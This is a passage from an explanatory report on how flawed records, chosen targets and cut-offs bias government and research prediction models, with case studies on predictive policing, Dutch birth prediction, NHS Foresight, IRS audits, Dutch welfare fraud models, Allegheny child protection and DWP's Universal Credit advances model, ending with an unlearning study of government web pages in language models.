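The comparison with true drug use assumes that national survey rates apply in Oakland and that people commit drug offences near home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she worked, Lum defends the second assumption by noting that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. She adds, correctly, that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. But the result does depend on the 20 per cent figure, which the researchers chose and did not measure.

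PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that the study used none of the company's actual predictions. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether software or human analysts had chosen the locations. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show that either was fair, because analysts often worked from the same records.

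Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop mathematically. They represent the records of two districts with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. In a simple version, each ball stands for a recorded crime and its colour shows the district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

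Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60 per cent of days in the first district and 50 per cent in the second. If both districts start with the same number of balls, the first will at first get about 55 per cent of the new ones. It then gets more patrols, which find more crimes, and in the long run nearly all patrols go there, although it has only slightly more crime. If the districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends largely on luck in the early days.

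Ensign and colleagues propose remedies that can be added to such software without rebuilding it. One way to break the loop in the simple urn is to weight each discovery in inverse proportion to the district's share of patrols. A crime found in a district with 20 per cent of patrols then counts four times as much as one found in a district with 80 per cent. The records settle at the true ratio of 6 to 5, as long as both districts still get some patrols and the force records where it sends them.

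In the urn model, every record comes from a patrol, but most real crime records do not. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* attributes around 80 per cent of reported crimes to reports from victims or witnesses and about 6 per cent to police at the scene. Feedback should therefore be much weaker for burglary than for drug possession, which usually has no victim to call the police.

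Isaac cites evidence that fits this. One study of American cities found that a 10 per cent increase in officers per resident was associated with an increase of only 1.54 per cent in the rate at which people reported household thefts. By contrast, New York's arrests for public marijuana possession rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after police changed their strategy. Policing can also reduce reporting. After officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have.

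Victims' reports introduce a separate bias, which Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied in a 2021 paper. If one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 30 per cent of them, while another has 60 and residents report 80 per cent, police record 30 in the first and 48 in the second. The software will send patrols to the district with less crime, even if patrols have no effect on the records.

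Simulations can leave out unequal reporting by assumption. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and then applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. It also assumes that the number of crimes officers detect depends only on how many officers there are, and that their presence deters no crime. The study lists these assumptions as limitations and predicts that the bias could even reverse direction in longer runs. Its results can't establish how unequal reporting would affect a real city.

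### When people respond to the score

People who know that a model will score them may change what goes into their records. Suppose that 30 per cent of households are poor, and that 80 per cent of poor households and 20 per cent of the others tell officials they have no savings. Among those who say so, 63 per cent are poor, which makes the answer useful for deciding who gets help. Once word spreads that this answer raises a household's score, half of the better-off households that used to report savings stop doing so. Now only 36 per cent of those who report no savings are poor, so the agency's scores are much less accurate even though its model has not changed.

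Isaac connects this with two rules. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something, which can happen even if nobody cheats. Campbell's law, which is about corruption, holds that the more weight a number has in decisions, the more people will distort it. Isaac cites a study of Chicago schools that found cheating by staff in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The Colombian poverty scores, which bunched at the cut-off after local officials received the formula, are another example.

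Retraining the model on newer records would reduce the weight it gives to the answer about savings, but people could then adapt to the new rule. A developer can rely more on facts that are hard to fake, such as the size of a house, though these may be less closely related to poverty. Testing on old records does not help the developer make this choice, because people gave those answers when there was no score to influence.

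## Prediction trials on whole-population registers

The simulations show how faulty records mislead a model, but they don't show how well a model can predict when the records are nearly complete and the label is accurate. The best evidence on that comes from the Netherlands, where researchers competed to predict who would have a child. A much larger project in England trained a model on the health records of 57 million people, but NHS England paused the project before the team had released any results.

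### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the PreFer competition. In 2024, teams received data from 2020 and earlier and had to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 had a child between 2021 and 2023. The organisers withheld some people's outcomes and used them to score the models.

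One dataset came from government registers and covered about 5.9 million people. It described their families, education, jobs, income, benefits and homes, and showed who their relatives, neighbours and colleagues were. The organisers left out medical treatments, prescriptions and health costs as too sensitive. They also excluded the 3.5 per cent of residents who had left the country by the end of 2023, because the registers could not show whether these people had had a child. Twelve teams used the registers and produced 11 valid models.

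The other set came from the LISS panel, which surveys a sample of Dutch households every year. It covers similar subjects, as well as health, values, relationships and plans. The panel had 6,877 members in the age range, but most had dropped out by 2021–23, so the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382. Forty-one teams submitted 69 valid models for this part.

Births suit a trial like this because officials record them accurately. When a model predicts a birth incorrectly, the likely reasons are missing information, a weak method or chance. False labels, which make exam marks and arrests hard to use, are almost never the cause.

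Curation did cause a problem, though, because Statistics Netherlands works out which unregistered couples live together and is more likely to identify a couple who later have a child. The household file for 2020 dates from April 2021, so some entries may already have reflected births that the models were supposed to predict. At most 4 per cent of the people in the test group who had a child were affected. Leaving these people out lowered the best register model's score from 0.59 to 0.58, but another model's fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Couples may be easier to predict anyway, so the drops don't prove that the models used the leaked information. A later edition of the file could have revealed more births.

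### Scoring the predictions

Only 15 per cent of people in the register data had a child in those three years. A rule that nobody would have one is therefore right 85 per cent of the time, and the best register model was right only 87 per cent of the time. Sivak and colleagues used the F1 score instead, which gives no credit for correctly predicting that someone will not have a child. It combines precision, here the share of predicted parents who did have a child, with recall, the share of people who had a child whom the model identified:

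F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 64 per cent, giving an F1 score of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Among 1,000 residents, of whom 150 had a child, it would predict a child for about 175 people. About 96 of those predictions would be correct, and the model would miss the other 54 people who had a child. The best survey model had a similar recall (66 per cent) but a precision of 91 per cent, giving a score of 0.76.

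These two scores are not directly comparable, because 22 per cent of people in the survey's test group had a child, and F1 tends to rise when the outcome is more common. With the same error rates in a group where 22 per cent had a child, the register model would have scored about 0.65.

The survey's birth rate was high because of people who dropped out. A woman who reported a birth in 2021 and then left the panel counted as having had a child, while one who left without reporting a birth was excluded because her outcome was unknown. The organisers therefore looked up missing outcomes in the registers, which lowered the rate in the training group to 15 per cent. They then removed parents from the test group at random until its rate matched.

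| Model | Share of test group who had a child | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best register model | 15% | 0.59 |
| Best register model, trained on a survey-sized sample | 15% | 0.50 |
| Best survey model, as submitted | 22% | 0.76 |
| Best survey model, training data corrected | 22% | 0.68 |
| Best survey model, training and test data corrected | 15% | 0.63 |
| Stated intentions only | 22% | 0.64 |
| Best survey model without stated intentions | 22% | 0.65 |

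After both corrections, the survey model's lead is small. Its test group had only 395 people, and the margin of error around its score of 0.63 runs from 0.56 to 0.69, which includes the register model's score. The two models also ranked people equally well, although on different test groups. Each had an 89 per cent chance of giving a higher score to a random person who had a child than to a random person who did not.

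For a fairer comparison, the organisers linked the survey's test group to the registers and ran both models on the same people. They measured the average squared difference between the predicted probability of having a child and the actual outcome. The register model, trained on about four million people, had an error of 0.12, while the survey model, trained on 1,688, had an error of 0.09, a gap too large to put down to chance. The survey model did have an advantage, because it had learned from members of the same panel.

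### The missing question

Much of the survey's predictive power came from two questions, which asked whether people expected to have more children and, if so, within how many years. A simple model that used only the answers to these questions scored 0.64, and just 38 per cent of the submitted survey models beat it. When the organisers removed these answers, the best model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and the score of another model, which used every available variable from 2017 to 2020, fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

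The registers don't record whether a couple hopes for a baby, because no Dutch office needs to know. Without stated intentions, the survey would probably have had no lead, since the higher birth rate in its test group still raises the score of 0.65. A register can show a marriage, a move to a larger house and a sister's new baby, and a model can learn that people with such records often have children soon. But two couples with identical records may have opposite plans, and training on more couples won't help the model tell them apart.

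Chance also limits how well any data can predict births. To estimate this limit, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partner and intentions were fully known and who always acted on their intentions. The only remaining uncertainty was chance in conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception. A model given 500,000 of these simulated people instead of the register data scored between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception. The true ceiling is probably lower, because people also lose jobs, separate and change their minds. Missing variables therefore do not explain the whole gap between 0.59 and the simulated ceiling. The register model was also worse at predicting births late in the three years, when the facts from 2020 were out of date.

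Survey data do not generally solve the problem of poor predictions. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) tested predictions of nearly 500 outcomes in education, finances, health and social relationships, using a rich survey that followed people over time. The predictions were mostly poor. Results were similar in an earlier competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for young people and their families. The best entries were only modestly better than a simple model with four variables. Births may be unusual in that many people plan them and can tell an interviewer so, whereas people do not plan evictions in the same way.

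### More data and newer models

The organisers retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. Its score improved little beyond about 100,000 people, although nearly four million were available for training. This result covers only one method and one fairly common outcome. A model that could use more of the detail in the registers might keep improving with larger samples.

Some evidence suggests that the full registers still improved prediction. When the organisers gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. To find out why, they built register models that used only variables the survey also had. Predictions from a model trained on 500,000 people didn't help, but those from one trained on about four million raised the score to 0.65. The rest of the gain came from variables found only in the registers. The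 test group was so small that gains of this size are uncertain.

Many researchers had hoped that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, would find patterns in life histories that older methods miss. An important reason was life2vec, a transformer trained on coded life events from registers covering six million Danes. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as showing that the order of events helps to predict deaths and other outcomes. That is a weaker result than showing that a transformer will beat simpler methods on any outcome a government cares about.

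One PreFer team tried a similar approach with the Dutch registers. It trained a transformer on about 19 million life sequences and then adapted it to predict births. Another team wrote out each person's records as a short biography and trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on the biographies. Both teams scored 0.57. The winning team scored 0.59 with gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that combines many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before. The team had picked about 100 variables by hand and left the software on its default settings.

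The language model's result is even less impressive than it looks, because each biography included a prediction from a decision-tree model, and the team attributes most of the score to that prediction. Versions without it did worse in the team's tests. In Sweden, Stark and colleagues found that language models trained on register data written out as text were also only slightly better than simpler methods at ranking people by their chance of moving.

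However, the Dutch trial was not a strong test of what language models can do now. The model had eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and limits on the secure computer kept each biography to about three pages. Liu and colleagues had more success with a model three times as large, which they trained on about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. Given part of someone's life, it correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for a decision-tree method. When predicting only the type of event, the model was right in 61.6 per cent of cases and the decision-tree method in 58.2 per cent, so most of the advantage was in timing. A better language model might therefore improve on 0.59 with the same Dutch registers, although it could infer people's plans only as far as other records reveal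 them.

### Foresight and the health records of England

Foresight, developed at King's College London and University College London, applies the same idea to patients' medical histories. It can estimate the chance of a future illness by predicting a patient's next events over many separate runs.

The first version used hospital records. Much of a patient's history exists only in written notes, so software converted doctors' free text into codes (*Foresight*, 2022). This version used data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to slides by one of the developers (Ellershaw, *Foresight*, 2025). The national version covers 57 million people but includes no written notes. It draws on eight datasets, including hospital admissions, vaccinations and GP records, from November 2018 to December 2023.

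Descriptions of the data disagree on its size. Ellershaw's slides give about 8 billion medical events, while NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives over 10 billion. A poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Foresight-SDE*, gives 13 billion events for only 51 million patients. The figures may describe different selections from the same records, but an outsider can't tell what was added or removed.

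The developers' main argument for national data is that it represents people whom research often leaves out. In King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), co-lead researcher Chris Tomlinson points to minority groups and rare diseases. He has a good case for rare diseases, and the Dutch plateau does not weaken it. In that trial, 100,000 people included about 15,000 who had a child, whereas a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would give Foresight at most 5,700 cases in all of England, and the hospital version about 150.

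The argument is weaker for minorities, because adding more patients' files doesn't fill in the diagnoses that doctors missed. ZME Science reports that the GP data also excludes people who opted out of sharing it, although the opt-out doesn't cover hospital and vaccination records.

Richard Dobson, who co-leads the work, calls the data "broad but shallow" and would like to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. Moving from one hospital to the whole country gave the model far more patients but less information about each. Judging by PreFer, the extra patients may not make up for the lost detail when the outcome being predicted is common. The data also covers a short period, so an illness diagnosed in 2010 appears only if someone recorded it again after November 2018.

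### The dispute over GP data

GPs had agreed to share patients' records for research on Covid-19. On 29 May 2025, three weeks after the developers announced the national model, a joint committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked NHS England to pause the project. It also wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee had not known that the developers were using the data to train an AI model. RCGP (2025) said that GPs needed to be sure nobody was using patients' data beyond its agreed scope.

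NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project. It defended the work by saying that a data sharing agreement covered it, that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement, and that approved researchers had worked only inside a secure system. This defence addresses worries about leaks better than it addresses the doctors' complaint about what the data was used for.

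It is debatable whether Foresight counts as Covid research. Ellershaw's slides describe tests of the model's predictions for about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a Covid infection and over all of 2023. The pandemic affected much of the health service, so a study of its indirect effects could reasonably be that broad. But the first aim on the slides is to show that the NHS can use routine national data to train AI models at scale, which is not specific to Covid.

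The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner that July, arguing that NHS England had been unable to show that it met its own obligations when it decided to use the data. NHS England's case study, last edited the same month, lists the project as paused. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) states that the team had still not submitted the project for approval, and that the team's 2026 paper contains no results from the national model because the pause came before the team had asked NHS staff to check any for release. medConfidential is a determined opponent of the project, but its account fits the slides, which list tests by age, sex and ethnicity without giving any scores.

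The claim that national scale helps minorities has therefore not been publicly tested. The planned tests could show whether the model predicts recorded illness less accurately for some groups, and whether it beats a simple statistical model. But they would compare its predictions with the health service's own diagnoses, so finding illnesses that doctors had missed would require an independent measurement.

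## Audits of government risk models

Few agencies that score people have an independent measurement to check the scores against. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is an exception because it audits some tax returns at random. Researchers who examine welfare and child protection models mostly have to rely on the agencies' own records. This makes it hard to tell whether an unfair result comes from the records, the outcome the agency chose to predict, the cut-off score or the way staff use the scores.

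### Tax audits in the United States

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024) that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it does not record taxpayers' race. They had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners check almost every line of a return.

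The researchers estimated each taxpayer's race from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Mortgage applications show how common a first name is in each racial group, and census data show the same for surnames and for areas of 600 to 3,000 people. The method combines them by multiplication:

odds of being Black = starting odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people and among everyone else. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, so the starting odds that someone is Black are 12 to 88. If their first name is three times as common among Black people, their surname twice as common and their neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 288 to 88, or a probability of 77 per cent.

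The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably untrue. To check the formula, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. The estimates were reasonably accurate.

Elzayn and colleagues had only a probability that each taxpayer was Black, which is not enough to measure the gap exactly, so they calculated a low and a high estimate. For the low estimate, they split each return between the groups, so that a return with a probability of 77 per cent counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black taxpayer. This hides some of the difference. Suppose 1,000 Black taxpayers and 1,000 others all have a probability of 50 per cent, and the IRS audits 12 of the Black taxpayers and 4 of the others. Splitting every return in half gives each group eight audits,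 so the estimated gap is zero.

The high estimate comes from fitting a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black, then comparing the rates at 0 and 1. This overstates the gap if the IRS has other reasons to audit people with a high probability, such as low incomes. In the North Carolina data, both errors ran in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, at 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. That is roughly 12 to 17 audits per 1,000 returns from Black taxpayers, compared with about 4 per 1,000 from others.

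Much of the racial gap in audit rates arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for working people on low and middle incomes. Claimants receive at least 40 per cent of audits of individuals, a legacy of a 1997 political deal that kept the credit in return for stricter enforcement. Black taxpayers may be more likely to claim the credit, but this does not fully explain the gap, because the IRS was also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to audit Black claimants as other claimants.

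### What the tax authority chose to look for

In 2014 an automated programme selected about three quarters of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns that the IRS audited. It uses fixed rules and risk scores, which draw on tax returns and other administrative records, such as those of births and custody decisions. Its stated aim is to find overclaimed refundable credits, meaning credits that the government pays out even when they exceed the tax a person owes.

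Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. Models that targeted overclaimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while models that targeted all unpaid tax selected Black claimants less often.

A model's target affects which taxpayers it ranks higher. Suppose a shop owner hides $40,000 of income and underpays by $8,000, of which $2,500 is credit she should not have received. An uncle claims $3,500 in credit for a nephew who lived with him for only five months, when the rules require more than half the year. A model that targets credits will rank the uncle higher, while one that targets all unpaid tax will rank the shop owner higher. In the real data, the people who underpaid most had hidden business income and were disproportionately non-Black, while returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break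 the rules on claiming children.

Much of the disparity therefore comes from a policy choice, and more accurate records would not remove it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) studied a narrower choice, between predicting whether a return is wrong and predicting how much tax is missing, which also affects how audits are distributed across income groups.

The gap is larger than racial differences in overclaimed credits would imply, and the records may explain some of the rest. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the available data, such as data on custody and parenthood, predict errors better for some racial groups than for others.

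Audit results can also be poor training labels. The IRS conducts 94 per cent of its EITC audits by post and generally refuses a claim if the claimant does not reply. The file then shows an incorrect claim, even if the claim was valid and the claimant never understood the letter. A model trained on such results would partly learn to predict who fails to answer letters.

If the IRS targeted all unpaid tax, it would find more of it with the same number of EITC audits, but each audit would cost more. The average EITC audit takes only five hours, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. The IRS also had fewer people for harder cases, because the number of examiners who audit in person fell by 25 to 40 per cent between 2010 and 2019.

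The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023 and promised to re-examine its causes. That September its commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of the EITC and some other credits. Fewer audits will spare people of every race, but among EITC claimants the ratio of audit rates between racial groups will change only if the IRS also changes how it selects claimants to audit.

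Elzayn and colleagues had unusually good access. Two of them worked at the IRS and the Treasury, and the team saw all the training data for EITC audits and almost all the facts used to select returns for audit. But confidentiality rules prevent them from describing the selection model, so readers cannot check how closely the simulations resemble it.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Rotterdam's welfare department trained its fraud model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, using the result of each investigation as the label. The model used 315 facts about each person, including their address, mental health history and hobbies. The city began using it in 2017 to help choose which people on benefits to investigate again. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reports that from 2018 the city automatically investigated thousands of people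 with high scores, and that hundreds lost their benefits.

Journalists made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries to find a model they could examine, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). Rotterdam was the only city to provide the model file, after a year of negotiation. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) adds that the journalists got the training data only because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts.

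Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used these files to rebuild the model and test how it scored people. Their article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, concludes that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score.

Some of this harm came from the city's choice to give the model facts such as a person's command of Dutch. The labels would remain a problem even without those facts, because caseworkers may have investigated some groups, such as young mothers, more readily than others. The journalists could not measure the effect of these selective labels, which would require checking a random sample of all benefit recipients.

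Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. Government-backed auditors had found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them, and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city later told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for bias before putting it into full use. The model scored new welfare applications by predicting whether each was worth investigating, and its training labels again came from caseworkers' past investigations. It used 15 facts that the city did not consider sensitive, and staff could inspect its calculations. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the official register of algorithms, also lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

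Early tests of Amsterdam's welfare model found bias against migrants and men. The developers reduced it by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. When they then tried the model on live applications, the bias reversed and worked against Dutch nationals and women, according to a commentator's account, The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*.

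One plausible explanation is that reweighting balances a model's errors only for people like those in the old files. Caseworkers had chosen those people for investigation, whereas the pilot included ordinary applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because a pilot produces few cases in each group.

The city concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective enough, and the register lists the model's end date as September 2023. In response to a public records request, the city released several versions of the model and data on how they had scored real applicants. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described this access as unprecedented in their 2025 investigation. However, the journalists relied on caseworkers' findings to determine whether a flag was mistaken, so they could not detect the caseworkers' own errors.

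The pilot limited the harm from these faults because the city found them before it used the model on every applicant. The city could not have found them with the old files alone, because the reweighted model had looked fair on those files.

### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, the tool produces a score from 1 to 20 that staff consider when deciding whether to investigate. The developers trained it on past calls linked to county records on child protection, jail and publicly funded treatment for addiction and mental illness.

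The first version predicted two outcomes. For children the county investigated, the label was whether they entered foster care within two years. For the others, it was whether someone reported them again in that time. Both are proxies for harm to a child, since officials and judges decide who enters foster care and a neighbour can make a second call out of spite. A later version stopped predicting repeat calls.

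In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objects that the records over-represent poor families. The county's files include a parent who goes to a public clinic for addiction treatment, but not one who pays for treatment privately. The tool can therefore give different scores to two families with the same problem. A better label would not fully solve this, because the files would still lack the facts about better-off families.

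The tool's defenders have some evidence from outside the child protection system. Vaithianathan and colleagues (2020), who include its developers, compared scores with records from a Pittsburgh children's hospital and found that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries. This supports the claim that the scores reflect real danger. It does not answer Eubanks's objection, because testing that would require comparing poor and better-off families whose children are equally at risk.

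A Stanford evaluation for the county (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) found that the tool moderately improved the selection of children who needed further help. Racial differences in case openings also shrank.

The hotline's staff seem to have limited the racial disparities in the scores. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had followed the scores alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children, compared with 9 points under the staff's actual decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a software fault produced some wrong scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Both studies used the county's records of scores and decisions, but neither had a measure of abuse in families that nobody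 had reported, and a smaller racial gap does not by itself show that more decisions were right.

### The UK benefits department's own analyses

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) examines its own model and publishes some of the results. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Since May 2022 a model has scored requests for fraud risk, and staff review high-scoring requests before paying.

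The model's training label comes from the outcomes of past advances, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record. DWP withholds everything else about the training data, including its size, its completeness and how staff cleaned it. Outsiders therefore cannot trace an unfair result to a particular fault in the records.

An internal DWP fairness analysis became public after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, made a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although DWP had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised DWP for doing too little to understand the model's effects, and DWP promised to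 publish its analyses.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an analysis published in July, covers the year to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred their requests to staff and how often staff then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A ratio of 1 means that two groups had the same rate.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
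|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 matters more than the seemingly alarming figure for people aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. Most people aged 66 and over cannot claim Universal Credit. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct much less often.

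DWP considers the results consistent when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It found problems under this test for people aged 45 and over and for non-UK nationals, and decided to retrain the model. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model in use.

This test can miss a problem. Couples pass it because both their ratios are below 1, but their referrals were correct only about a quarter as often as single people's. The analysis does not give the share of single people's referrals that staff confirmed. If it was half, 50 of every 100 referrals of single people would be unfounded, and the same number of requests from couples would produce 83 referrals, 73 of them unfounded. For equal numbers of requests, couples would have more unfounded referrals than single people if staff confirmed more than about 21 per cent of single people's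 referrals.

Equal accuracy can still produce unequal treatment. Staff confirmed referrals of UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Unfounded referrals were therefore also more than twice as common among requests from this group.

The cut-off could account for part of these gaps. If the model refers only requests with very high scores, a modest difference between two groups' average scores can produce a large difference in referrals. DWP could check this by publishing the ratios at several cut-offs.

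An unfounded referral causes little delay for most people. The median wait was one day when staff approved a referred request, while requests that no fraud check had flagged were paid the same day. Wrongly refusing someone who needs the money would do more harm, but the analysis cannot detect wrongful refusals because it counts a referral as correct whenever the request is refused.

DWP tries to keep the model from influencing staff, who do not see the score or know that the model made the referral, and whose cases include a random sample of requests with low scores. This sample also reduces the selective labels problem, because it shows the outcome for some requests that the model would have let through. DWP found that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection. But hiding the score would not help if staff wrongly refused people whose foreign documents they found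 hard to check.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could not test for most forms of discrimination. Universal Credit claimants do not have to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, and fewer than 70 per cent of those the model flagged gave usable answers. Age was the only characteristic DWP analysed that it considers protected by equality law. DWP says nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

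### Disputed benefits and new uses

DWP says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud, but the evidence for this is weak. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), the department's most senior official told Parliament that about 100,000 fraudulent requests had cost £100 million to £150 million over the 18 months studied in a 2020 report. The estimate for 2021–22, before the model came into use, had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million, even under a wider definition of fraud. For 2024–25, it was between zero and £60 million. The last two ranges overlap too much to show whether fraud fell after DWP began using the model.

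Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. He attributed a larger indirect effect to the department's fraud controls as a whole. He also acknowledged that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, visited DWP and saw classified information about the model. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the visit reassured the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor, and the IMA took no further action. This assurance is not enough, because a model can refer more non-UK nationals by using other facts associated with nationality, much as the IRS audits more Black taxpayers without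 using race. The IMA may have seen evidence that addresses this, but its published decision does not explain the ratio of 2.27.

The advances model is unlikely to remain the only one in regular use. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, also reports disparities in several pilot models. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, with results by protected characteristic. DWP replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no figures. That reply is consistent with using the advances model, which sends requests to staff for a decision before payment.

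In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. Staff will make the decisions, as they do with advances. DWP could estimate how many incorrect claims the model misses in each group if it also reviewed a random sample of claims, using staff who did not know which ones the model had chosen.

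## Language models and government text

Developers rarely disclose which texts they trained their language models on, so outsiders have to infer from a model's answers how much it depends on government sources.

### Making models forget welfare pages

The cleanest test would be to train a model twice, once with government pages and once without, but this is very expensive and outsiders lack the training data. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) of the Open Data Institute instead used a technique called unlearning to reduce the pages' influence on existing models. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Unlearning raises the loss on the chosen pages while keeping the loss on other text roughly steady.

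The researchers chose about 20 government web pages on Universal Credit, Child Benefit and other support. They tested five small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with roughly two to eight billion parameters. Each model answered the same 18 questions before and after unlearning. Majithia then compared the answers with the pages and counted wrong, missing and invented facts.

Knowledge errors rose by 42.6 per cent on average after unlearning. At that rate, a model that made 50 errors before unlearning would make about 71 afterwards. The increase is in the number of errors, not the share of answers that are wrong, because one answer can contain several errors.

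The effect varied a lot between questions. Answers about mental health support for veterans did not get worse, while answers about how Child Benefit interacts with Universal Credit got much worse. For each question, Majithia and Simperl counted how many of the first ten non-government results in a Google search could answer it. The models' answers worsened less on questions that more of these results could answer. A model can learn a widely reported fact from charities and newspapers, so the government's page probably matters most when few others have covered the subject.

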